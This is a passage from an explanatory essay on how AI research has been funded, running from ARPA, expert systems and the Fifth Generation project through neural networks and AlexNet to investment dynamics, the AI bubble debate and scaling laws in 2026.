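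Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. ARPA's payments to the leading AI laboratories hardly fell, but its officials began to demand more tangible results. For example, a speech recognition programme began in 1971 and cost $3 million a year for five years. Its advisers aimed for a system that could handle 1,000 words. Harpy, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had fully agreed in advance how to test the systems. DARPA ended the programme without the planned second stage.

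The research survived. James and Janet Baker, two students in the programme, had largely ignored grammar and meaning and relied on how likely sounds and words were to follow one another. They moved to IBM, where another group was developing a similar method. IBM was looking for new uses for its large computers, according to *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. The Bakers' program there took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. They later founded Dragon Systems, which was funded partly by government contracts. In 1997, once desktop computers were fast enough, the company released a program that could take dictation at a natural pace. The statistical method had worked in the 1970s, but computing had to get cheaper for twenty years before customers could use it.

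Some histories call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period in which funding and enthusiasm for AI collapse. Haigh disagrees. Membership of the main American association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than discoveries, but these figures make it unlikely that funding cuts at a few famous laboratories stopped the field from growing.

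### The expert-systems boom

Large-scale commercial investment in AI began in the 1980s with expert systems. To build one, a programmer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules, such as "if the bacteria have this shape and the patient has that symptom, suspect this infection". A separate program then applied the rules to each new case.

The method came from Dendral, which Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford University began in 1965 to work out the structure of chemical compounds. NASA and DARPA paid for it. The best-known commercial success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check that customers' orders contained the right parts. XCON began with 480 rules, written in a language that DARPA had helped fund. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related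 system saved it more than $40 million a year.

According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), firms were investing about $1 billion a year in AI by 1985. In this case, public agencies first paid for about fifteen years of research, a few systems worked, and then investors followed.

The investors had misjudged the cost of maintaining expert systems. A system's answers became unreliable at the edge of what its rules covered, and somebody had to update the rules whenever products or procedures changed. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, which few other companies could afford.

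Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which start-ups with close links to universities began selling at about the same time. Oracle and other database firms prospered because their products became standard in ordinary companies. Both technologies attracted investors, so a lack of early funding can't explain why only databases lasted.

Several firms also sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp. General-purpose machines from companies such as Sun Microsystems soon overtook them because far more customers were paying for improvements. The large video game market likewise paid for improvements to chips that later helped neural networks.

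### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that reasoned with stored knowledge. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts the project's cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years. Feigenbaum and others warned that Japan would overtake the American computer industry, and DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. The table compares the spending. Its federal totals include AI research under Strategic Computing, which also paid for chips and supercomputers.

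| Source of money | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, average for 1982–1992 | Nearly 40 million |
| Strategic Computing, planned average from 1983 | 100 million |
| All US federal AI research, 1984 | 106 million |
| All US federal AI research, 1988 | 274 million |
| Commercial investment in AI, 1985 | About 1 billion |

The Japanese project produced five models of a machine for logical reasoning, one with 512 processors working in parallel. A 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it. The computer industry had meanwhile taken a different approach. The project did train many engineers, and Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend it by arguing that its purpose was basic research,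 not commercial success.

Japan's project may have missed its main goals because Japan spent too little. Tokyo Weekender notes that the project's cost never exceeded 1 per cent of what the Japanese electronics industry spent on research each year. But Strategic Computing had more than twice the annual budget and also missed its main goals.

According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support for Strategic Computing by describing what it could deliver: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. About 60 per cent of the money went to industry. The plan assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. DARPA abandoned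 the vehicle at the end of 1987. Better hardware eventually transformed AI, but only in combination with different methods.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. Another review, Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, observes that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding. The comparison is a little unfair, because Berners-Lee could use networks that governments had funded for decades.

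### What survived the collapse

At a conference in 1984, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Much of this had happened by the end of the decade. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999.

Applied AI work continued under other names. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though the National Research Council notes that looser rules on patenting algorithms contributed to the increase. Private firms held most of these patents. Software companies built the rules of expert systems into databases and business programs. The American military used an AI program to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and a former director of ARPA reportedly thought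 this use alone had justified all the agency's spending on AI.

Some of the unsuccessful projects also helped later ones. Further research built on Carnegie Mellon's work on the self-driving vehicle. In the 2000s DARPA tried again to combine many abilities in one system. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) credits those projects with the first self-driving cars and Apple's assistant Siri.

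### Neural networks in the lean years

Most AI funding in the 1980s went to programs that followed written rules. Neural networks, which learn from examples, received much less, so their history is evidence of what researchers could achieve without a funding boom.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used US Navy money to build an early version, the Perceptron, which had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such a network could recognise. For example, it cannot learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Extra layers remove this limit but make it much harder to work out which weights caused a mistake.

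Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight in a neural network would affect the output, using a single pass from the output back to the input. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second. With an input of 1 and weights of 2 and 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the weights need to come down. Reducing the first by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3, and reducing the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. Without backpropagation, a program might have to change each weight separately and run the network again, which would take 60 million runs for a network with 60 million weights.

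Discovering backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, did not require a large budget. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it to train networks in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in a 1986 article in Nature.

Business paid for one important success. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, began training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read postcodes. By 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. Lighthill had written in the 1970s that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". But digits are an easy case, since there are only ten, and this success did not lead to a large increase in investment.

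Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relied largely on public money, supported a small network of researchers he directed, including Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, roughly a thousandth of what the American government spent on AI in 1988.

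Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people at first. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. Money could help with the first two problems, but the last two required better ideas.

### Graphics chips and ImageNet

A computer drawing a video game scene has to do similar arithmetic for millions of pixels, many times a second. Graphics chips therefore contain hundreds or thousands of small processors that work at the same time. Neural networks also need huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another, so the same chips suit them well. Game players, hardly any of whom were thinking about AI, paid for the development of these chips.

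Early graphics chips were difficult to use for anything else because programmers had to express every calculation as a drawing task. Ian Buck, a Stanford student, developed a language that avoided this, and Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, hired him. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a set of tools for general-purpose programming, and built the necessary circuits into its new gaming chips. Its annual research spending rose from about $550 million to about $850 million between its 2007 and 2009 financial years, though only part of this went to CUDA. The company hoped to sell to scientists, engineers and oil companies. It was investing in expectation of a market, as the demand-pull view describes, but it had not foreseen the market that later mattered most.

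In 2009 Stanford researchers reported that graphics chips trained some neural networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. That summer Hinton and two of his students worked on speech recognition at Microsoft. Within months they matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

Researchers also lacked data. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, began ImageNet in 2007 because she thought computer vision needed far more examples. She struggled to get grants for it. Her team collected pictures from the internet and paid nearly 50,000 people, through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each picture showed. ImageNet was an academic project, but it depended on commercial services and on millions of people who had bought digital cameras for their own purposes. In 2010 it became the basis of an annual competition in which programs had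 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 competition with a network now called AlexNet. It had about 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they detected the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, as LeCun's digit readers had.

Krizhevsky used two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each, to train the network on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five to six days. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so he divided the network between them.

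A program could make five guesses for each picture, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong. Marovi's *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs* reports that AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, while the next-best team's was 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily.

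Hinton and the two students then formed a company with no products and put it up for auction. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the start-up DeepMind bid. Google won with an offer of $44 million and announced the purchase in March 2013.

### Did the ideas wait for hardware, or the investors for results?

The dates suggest that the ideas existed before the hardware they needed. LeCun had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation by 1989. Nordhaus's estimates of the falling cost of computing imply that the computing power $1,000 bought in 2006 would have cost about $650 million in 1986, and AlexNet's two graphics cards provided far more computing power per dollar than a 2006 computer. Enough hardware to train AlexNet in a week would probably have cost more in 1986 than the entire Strategic Computing program. Larger grants for neural networks could have paid for more researchers, but not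 for that much hardware.

Other researchers were close to the same result. A group in Lugano, Switzerland, won a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest with convolutional networks trained on graphics chips. As with the telephone and aluminium, several people arrived at similar results soon after the parts they needed became available.

Without video games, a result like AlexNet's would probably still have come, but several years later. By a rough calculation, ordinary processors would have needed nearly seven years to make up a 70-fold disadvantage, or under four years to make up a tenfold one, if costs had kept halving every 1.1 years as they did before 2006. Progress in ordinary processors later slowed, so the real delay could have been longer.

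Hardware alone was not enough. The other teams in the 2012 competition had the same pictures and could buy the same graphics cards, yet the runner-up did no better than the previous year's winner, whose error rate was 25.8 per cent. AlexNet also used recently improved methods. In one test on a smaller set of pictures, a simpler kind of unit let a network learn six times as fast. A technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training, kept AlexNet from merely memorising its examples.

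The history also supports the view that business investment followed the results. Microsoft and Google began working on neural networks before 2012, but only on a modest scale and after academic groups had shown what the method could do. Until then, universities and public agencies had paid for most of the research. Several groups were working on similar networks, so losing any one grant might have made little difference. But if all of them had lost their funding in the 1990s, there might have been nobody ready to use the graphics chips when they became available.

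Business investment in chips for games came before the AlexNet breakthrough of 2012 and helped determine when it happened, while most investment in neural networks themselves came afterwards. By the end of that year, anyone could buy AlexNet's hardware for about $1,000, and Google paid $44 million for a three-person company with the expertise to use it.

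## Why investors pay for AI before it makes a profit

Google bought the company founded by AlexNet's creators for what they might do next. Investors have funded AI for the same kind of reason ever since, and by 2026 they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. They hope for later inventions and customers, and their spending changes the odds that either will appear.

### How a forecast raises money

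Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente described this effect in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). A researcher's promise attracts a sponsor. Once the sponsor has paid, the promise becomes a target the researcher has to meet, and other laboratories adopt it because they don't want to be left out. Van Lente calls this a promise-requirement cycle. The chipmakers' shared roadmap worked in much the same way.

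Suppose a laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of building a machine worth $50 billion if it gets $10 billion, and no chance without the money. Investors who believe this will pay, because the expected value is $15 billion. If investors think the machine is impossible, they will keep their money, nobody will build it, and they will seem to have been right. But if the true chance is 2 per cent, the $10 billion buys an expected value of only $1 billion, however confident everyone is. Investors' belief in a forecast can make it come true only if their money can advance the technology. Japan's Fifth Generation project had money and a widely believed forecast but missed many of its goals.

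Investors are badly placed to know whether AI will make a profit. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, found that the people who built the guidance systems were less sure of them than the officials who relied on them.

Firms may also spend because they fear what a rival will do. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres, and the new customers are worth $160 billion in total.

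| | Rival waits | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $0 | Loses $80 billion of existing business |
| Firm spends | Gains $60 billion | Loses $20 billion |

Each firm does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and both lose $20 billion, even though neither has misjudged the technology. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, came close to describing this position in October 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes him telling analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in".

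### Backers who believed in the singularity

Some of the earliest money for today's AI companies came from people who took the singularity seriously. In 2006 the Singularity Institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit when they were looking for money to start DeepMind. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), they used the occasion to meet Thiel, and his firm soon invested £1.4 million. Hassabis later said he had needed somebody crazy enough to fund a company whose goal was general intelligence.

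Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind. He had become worried about superhuman AI after reading Yudkowsky, and wanted some influence over how people built it. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

These investments came before AlexNet, so they are an exception to the pattern of businesses waiting for results before investing. They were also tiny by later standards and funded researchers who were already working on the problem.

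OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose backers pledged $1 billion. It later said it had received about $130 million in donations. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was creating a profit-seeking arm because it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, hiring, and AI supercomputers. They knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while keeping to its mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further returns would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

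OpenAI needed capital because its researchers had concluded that better AI would take far more computing, and they changed the organisation to pay for it. The offer attracted investors who believed the return could be very large. Sam Altman told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make a return for investors. An investor who risks $1 billion for a possible $100 billion needs only a 1 per cent chance of the full return to break even on average. Profits after a singularity may be unpredictable, however, and OpenAI warned investors that nobody could say what role money would play once such a system existed.

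In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock prospectus that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, as Good imagined, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

### Perez and the railways

The economist Carlota Perez argues that earlier technologies attracted the same rush of investment. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions and dates the start of each: mechanised cotton in 1771, railways in 1829, steel and electricity in 1875, cars and mass production in 1908, and microprocessors in 1971. In each, a breakthrough shows investors that a new kind of business could be very profitable, just as older industries are running out of good opportunities. Financiers fund more capacity in the new industry than customers yet need, and bid up share prices until they crash. Established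 firms and governments then spread the technology through the rest of the economy over a longer, steadier period.

Britain's railway network grew rapidly in the 1840s even though many of its investors lost money. Suppose a line cost £1 million to build and its promoters forecast a profit of £100,000 a year. Investors content with a 5 per cent return would value it at £2 million. If the line then earned only £40,000 a year, its value would fall to £800,000, and anyone who had bought at £2 million would have lost 60 per cent. The trains would keep running, because fares still covered their running costs. Actual railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned many of the lines that Parliament had approved, but the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850.

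In Perez's account, innovation starts each revolution, and finance determines how fast and how wastefully its infrastructure gets built. The evidence is thin, since five revolutions chosen in hindsight can fit many patterns. AI's place in the account is also unclear. Perez has argued that AI is part of the revolution that began in 1971. That would make the dot-com boom of the 1990s that revolution's financial frenzy and leave the present frenzy unexplained.

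### Money spent, earned and hoped for in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for most of the buildings and chips. By Fitzgerald's count, their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 passed $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

Until recently they could cover this from advertising, online shopping and software. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that between January and September 2026, these four firms and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. Spending exceeded operating cash for the first time since 2011. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*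 (2026).

The companies that develop the leading models depend more on outside money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gave investors their first full view of such a company's accounts. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) also covers the third quarter.

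OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of its presentations to investors and from people who know its finances. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. The table uses the larger figure, which includes the cost of paying staff in shares, from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

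| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Commitments to buy computing | $895 billion | About $750 billion |

Only the first row shows actual revenue from customers. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year. A potter who sold $2,000 of pots in December could report annualised revenue of $24,000, even if nobody bought a pot in January.

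Anthropic's net loss is far larger than its operating loss and is a poor guide to the business. The company had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), and $94.3 billion of that came from financing agreements, mainly notes that holders can exchange for shares. These notes became a larger liability as the company's value rose.

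Companies' revenue forecasts are much less certain, and can be too low or too high. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to reach up to about $26 billion in 2026. By October 2026, the actual figure was three times that. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but it was $50 billion in both September and November. OpenAI also expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, and will miss that forecast by more than half if sales stay at their November level.

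Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled. People familiar with its finances blamed the slowdown largely on the disappointing debut of the next model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had plenty of capital during both the surge and the slowdown. If that explanation is right, money can pay for the next model, but customers still decide within weeks whether it is good enough.

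Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised about $93.5 billion, including $91.6 billion for the company, and that the company sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies. Some of these buyers also supply Anthropic, so part of their money will come back to them as sales.

Estimates of the company's value changed much faster than the company itself. The Paypers reports estimates of up to $2 trillion in early October and $1.2–1.3 trillion after share prices fell on 5 November. On the first day of trading, the value briefly passed $2 trillion.

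### Capital as the agent

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks it is a mistake to look for the people in charge of this process. In *Meltdown* (1994), he wrote that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". A year earlier, in *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself out of its enemies' resources.

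Land's position, known as accelerationism, is that profits pay for machines, and better machines bring more profits. Firms that reinvest grow and take customers from those that don't. Over time the economy fills up with organisations that speed up this process, whatever the people inside them want. He thinks humans will eventually have no part in the process.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the idea in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) but reversed its conclusion. In his "techno-capital machine", markets and technology combine in an endless upward spiral that serves people. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in persuading others not to slow them down. His optimism also doesn't follow from the mechanism, because competition rewards firms for serving whoever can pay, and in Nordhaus's model workers' share of income falls towards zero as machines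 take over.

Anthropic's conduct offers some support for Land's view. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to release new capabilities more slowly, yet the company released a new model in September to keep up with OpenAI. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless its rivals do too.

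But selection is different from agency. Natural selection produced eyes without having a goal, and competition can likewise produce data centres without capital having one. The distinction matters because competition between firms depends on property law, contracts and courts, which governments can change. Owners can also limit what investors control. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a special share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Investors bought the other shares anyway. The founders may still feel pressure from competitors, but other shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters.

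The history of AI funding also fits poorly with Land's claim that capital has been building AI all along. Private investors largely abandoned the field after the 1980s, and public agencies kept neural network research going. Land could answer that video-game players were meanwhile paying for the chips AI later used. But then both the presence and the absence of investors would count as evidence for his theory, and it is hard to imagine what would count against it.

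Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams object from the left in their *#Accelerate* manifesto (2013), arguing that capitalism now holds technology back by directing it towards small improvements in consumer gadgets. That complaint doesn't fit the spending of 2026 well, but they are right more generally that the most profitable research doesn't necessarily advance technology the most.

### The bubble dispute

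A bubble exists when investors pay more for shares or equipment than future profits will justify. The technology can still be useful, as the railways were, so impressive AI models don't rule out a bubble.

The strongest evidence against a bubble is that customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 13 times that of a year earlier and nearly covered its operating costs. Google's cloud business doubled its revenue in a year and more than tripled its operating profit. Microsoft's finance chief says demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

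However, demand at today's prices is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in, so its investors are in effect paying part of its customers' bills. Higher prices would test how much those customers want the product. Some of the cloud companies' growth also depends on AI companies spending their investors' money.

These investments need a lot of revenue to pay off. Google says that about 65 per cent of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the four largest spenders all divide their $730 billion this way, and the data centres last 20 years on average, what they buy in 2026 will lose about $90 billion in value every year. Revenue from customers has to cover that loss as well as electricity, staff and a return for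 investors, and the firms plan to spend more in 2027. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are profitable enough to absorb a bad year or two, but sustained losses of that size would be harder to absorb.

Investors were divided at the end of 2026. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in one day in October, even though its cloud revenue had doubled, while Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a research firm, suggests in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some buyers may simply have feared missing a rare opportunity. The accounts show that demand is real and has grown faster than some of the companies predicted, but the companies' commitments assume that it will keep growing at a rate with little precedent. Anthropic tells investors not to expect comparable growth in the future.

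### What a crash would undo

A crash would first disrupt AI companies' plans. Anthropic warns that its suppliers borrow to buy chips and that, if they can't get credit, the computing it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. OpenAI is more exposed. Dina cites a July presentation in which OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, over twice the roughly $130 billion it held at the end of September. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Anthropic would have more time, because it held a similar amount at the end of June and has since raised nearly $118 billion more by selling shares.

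Much of the progress in AI would survive a crash in investment. Trained models would still work, researchers would still know how to make them, and anyone could keep using published methods. Bankrupt owners might sell their chips cheaply to universities or smaller firms. In the 1990s, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and after the crash that cheap capacity helped online video spread.

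But most of the money now goes on equipment that wears out faster than railway track. A line from the 1840s could carry trains for decades with repairs, whereas an AI server is expected to last about six years. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and a later investor could fill them with new chips. If nobody did so within those six years, most of the computing power bought during the boom would be gone.

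## What spending on computing power buys

Most of the money that investors put into AI pays for computing power. Firms buy chips, buildings and electricity, which let them train larger models on more text. These models predict text with fewer errors, and better prediction usually brings new abilities, though this last step is the least reliable.

### From dollars to FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion for each gigawatt its servers draw, of which about $30 billion goes on computing equipment. A gigawatt is roughly the power used by a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar estimate, with an initial cost of $38 billion and running costs of $0.9 billion a year. Electricity is therefore a small part of the total, and firms can afford to pay well above the normal price for it.

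Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. A dollar then buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, though it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

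### The scaling law

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error by the probability it gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. The error is zero if the model was certain of the right fragment, about 2.1 if it gave that fragment one chance in eight, and higher still if it gave less. A scaling law relates the average error to the compute used in training:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

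L is the average prediction error on text the model has not seen, and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because no one can always predict what a writer will put next. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible error, where A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Economists would call α an elasticity, since 1 per cent more compute cuts the reducible error by about α per cent.

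*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured α of 0.093 for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, a cut of about 19 per cent. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times the compute (2^(1/0.093)).

The exponent varies between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 in 2022, using different text and splitting it into fragments differently. With that exponent, halving the reducible error takes only about 90 times the compute.

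| Increase in compute | Reducible error removed (α = 0.093) | Reducible error removed (α = 0.154) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19% | 30% |
| 100 times | 35% | 51% |
| 1,000 times | 47% | 65% |
| 10,000 times | 58% | 76% |

Some published exponents are even lower, around 0.05, but a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows that these describe the total error, including the part that compute cannot remove (E). When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from six models of different sizes, leaving out E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

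The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local description of one set of experiments, because different conditions give different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so applying their exponent to the largest commercial models is a long extrapolation.

### The research that told investors what to buy

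Researchers had to discover this formula before investors could use it. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues reported that the error of language models fell along a smooth curve as training text grew, and that two quite different network designs followed the same curve. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues then published a law for compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and offered it as a way to predict performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and their coauthor Dario Amodei later helped found Anthropic.

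With such a law, a firm can train a series of small models cheaply, fit a curve to their errors, and estimate what a model with a hundred times the compute would achieve before paying for it. Ted Moskovitz, who heads the Anthropic team that does this, described the work in an interview with Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, which notes that spending more on data and compute was once a contrarian bet.

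Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI came about six months before the 2020 paper, so the published law didn't start the spending, but it gave later investors a reason to expect returns they would otherwise have had to guess at. Kaplan and colleagues mistakenly advised putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Firms that followed the earlier advice got less for their money until researchers corrected it.

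### From lower error to new abilities

At the scale of today's models, the improvement in prediction looks small. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law with an E of 1.7 and an α of 0.155. By that formula, raising compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP raises the probability that a model typically assigns to the right fragment from about 15 per cent to 16.5 per cent. Even unlimited compute would raise it only to about 18 per cent.

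Small gains in accuracy can still matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task 8 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent. A customer would see that the model usually failed at the task before and now often succeeds.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that as prediction error falls, scores on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a scaling law directly to the rate at which models solve benchmark problems, rather than to prediction error. Individual abilities are harder to forecast. For example, the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that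 models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step.

Models with the same prediction error can also differ widely in ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. The prediction errors are on a different scale from those above.

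| Model | Prediction error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The difference comes mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. This can cost far less than enlarging the first stage. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used little extra compute to get from GPT-4o to o1, yet o1 scored 77 per cent on one set of graduate-level science questions, up from 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning worked only because the underlying model was already good.

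Models with lower prediction error still seem to be more capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower error and a clearly higher capability score than the company's best public model. So spending on the first stage of training was still making models more capable at the end of 2026, but the scaling law alone gives a poor estimate of how much.

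### More spending, cheaper chips and longer runs

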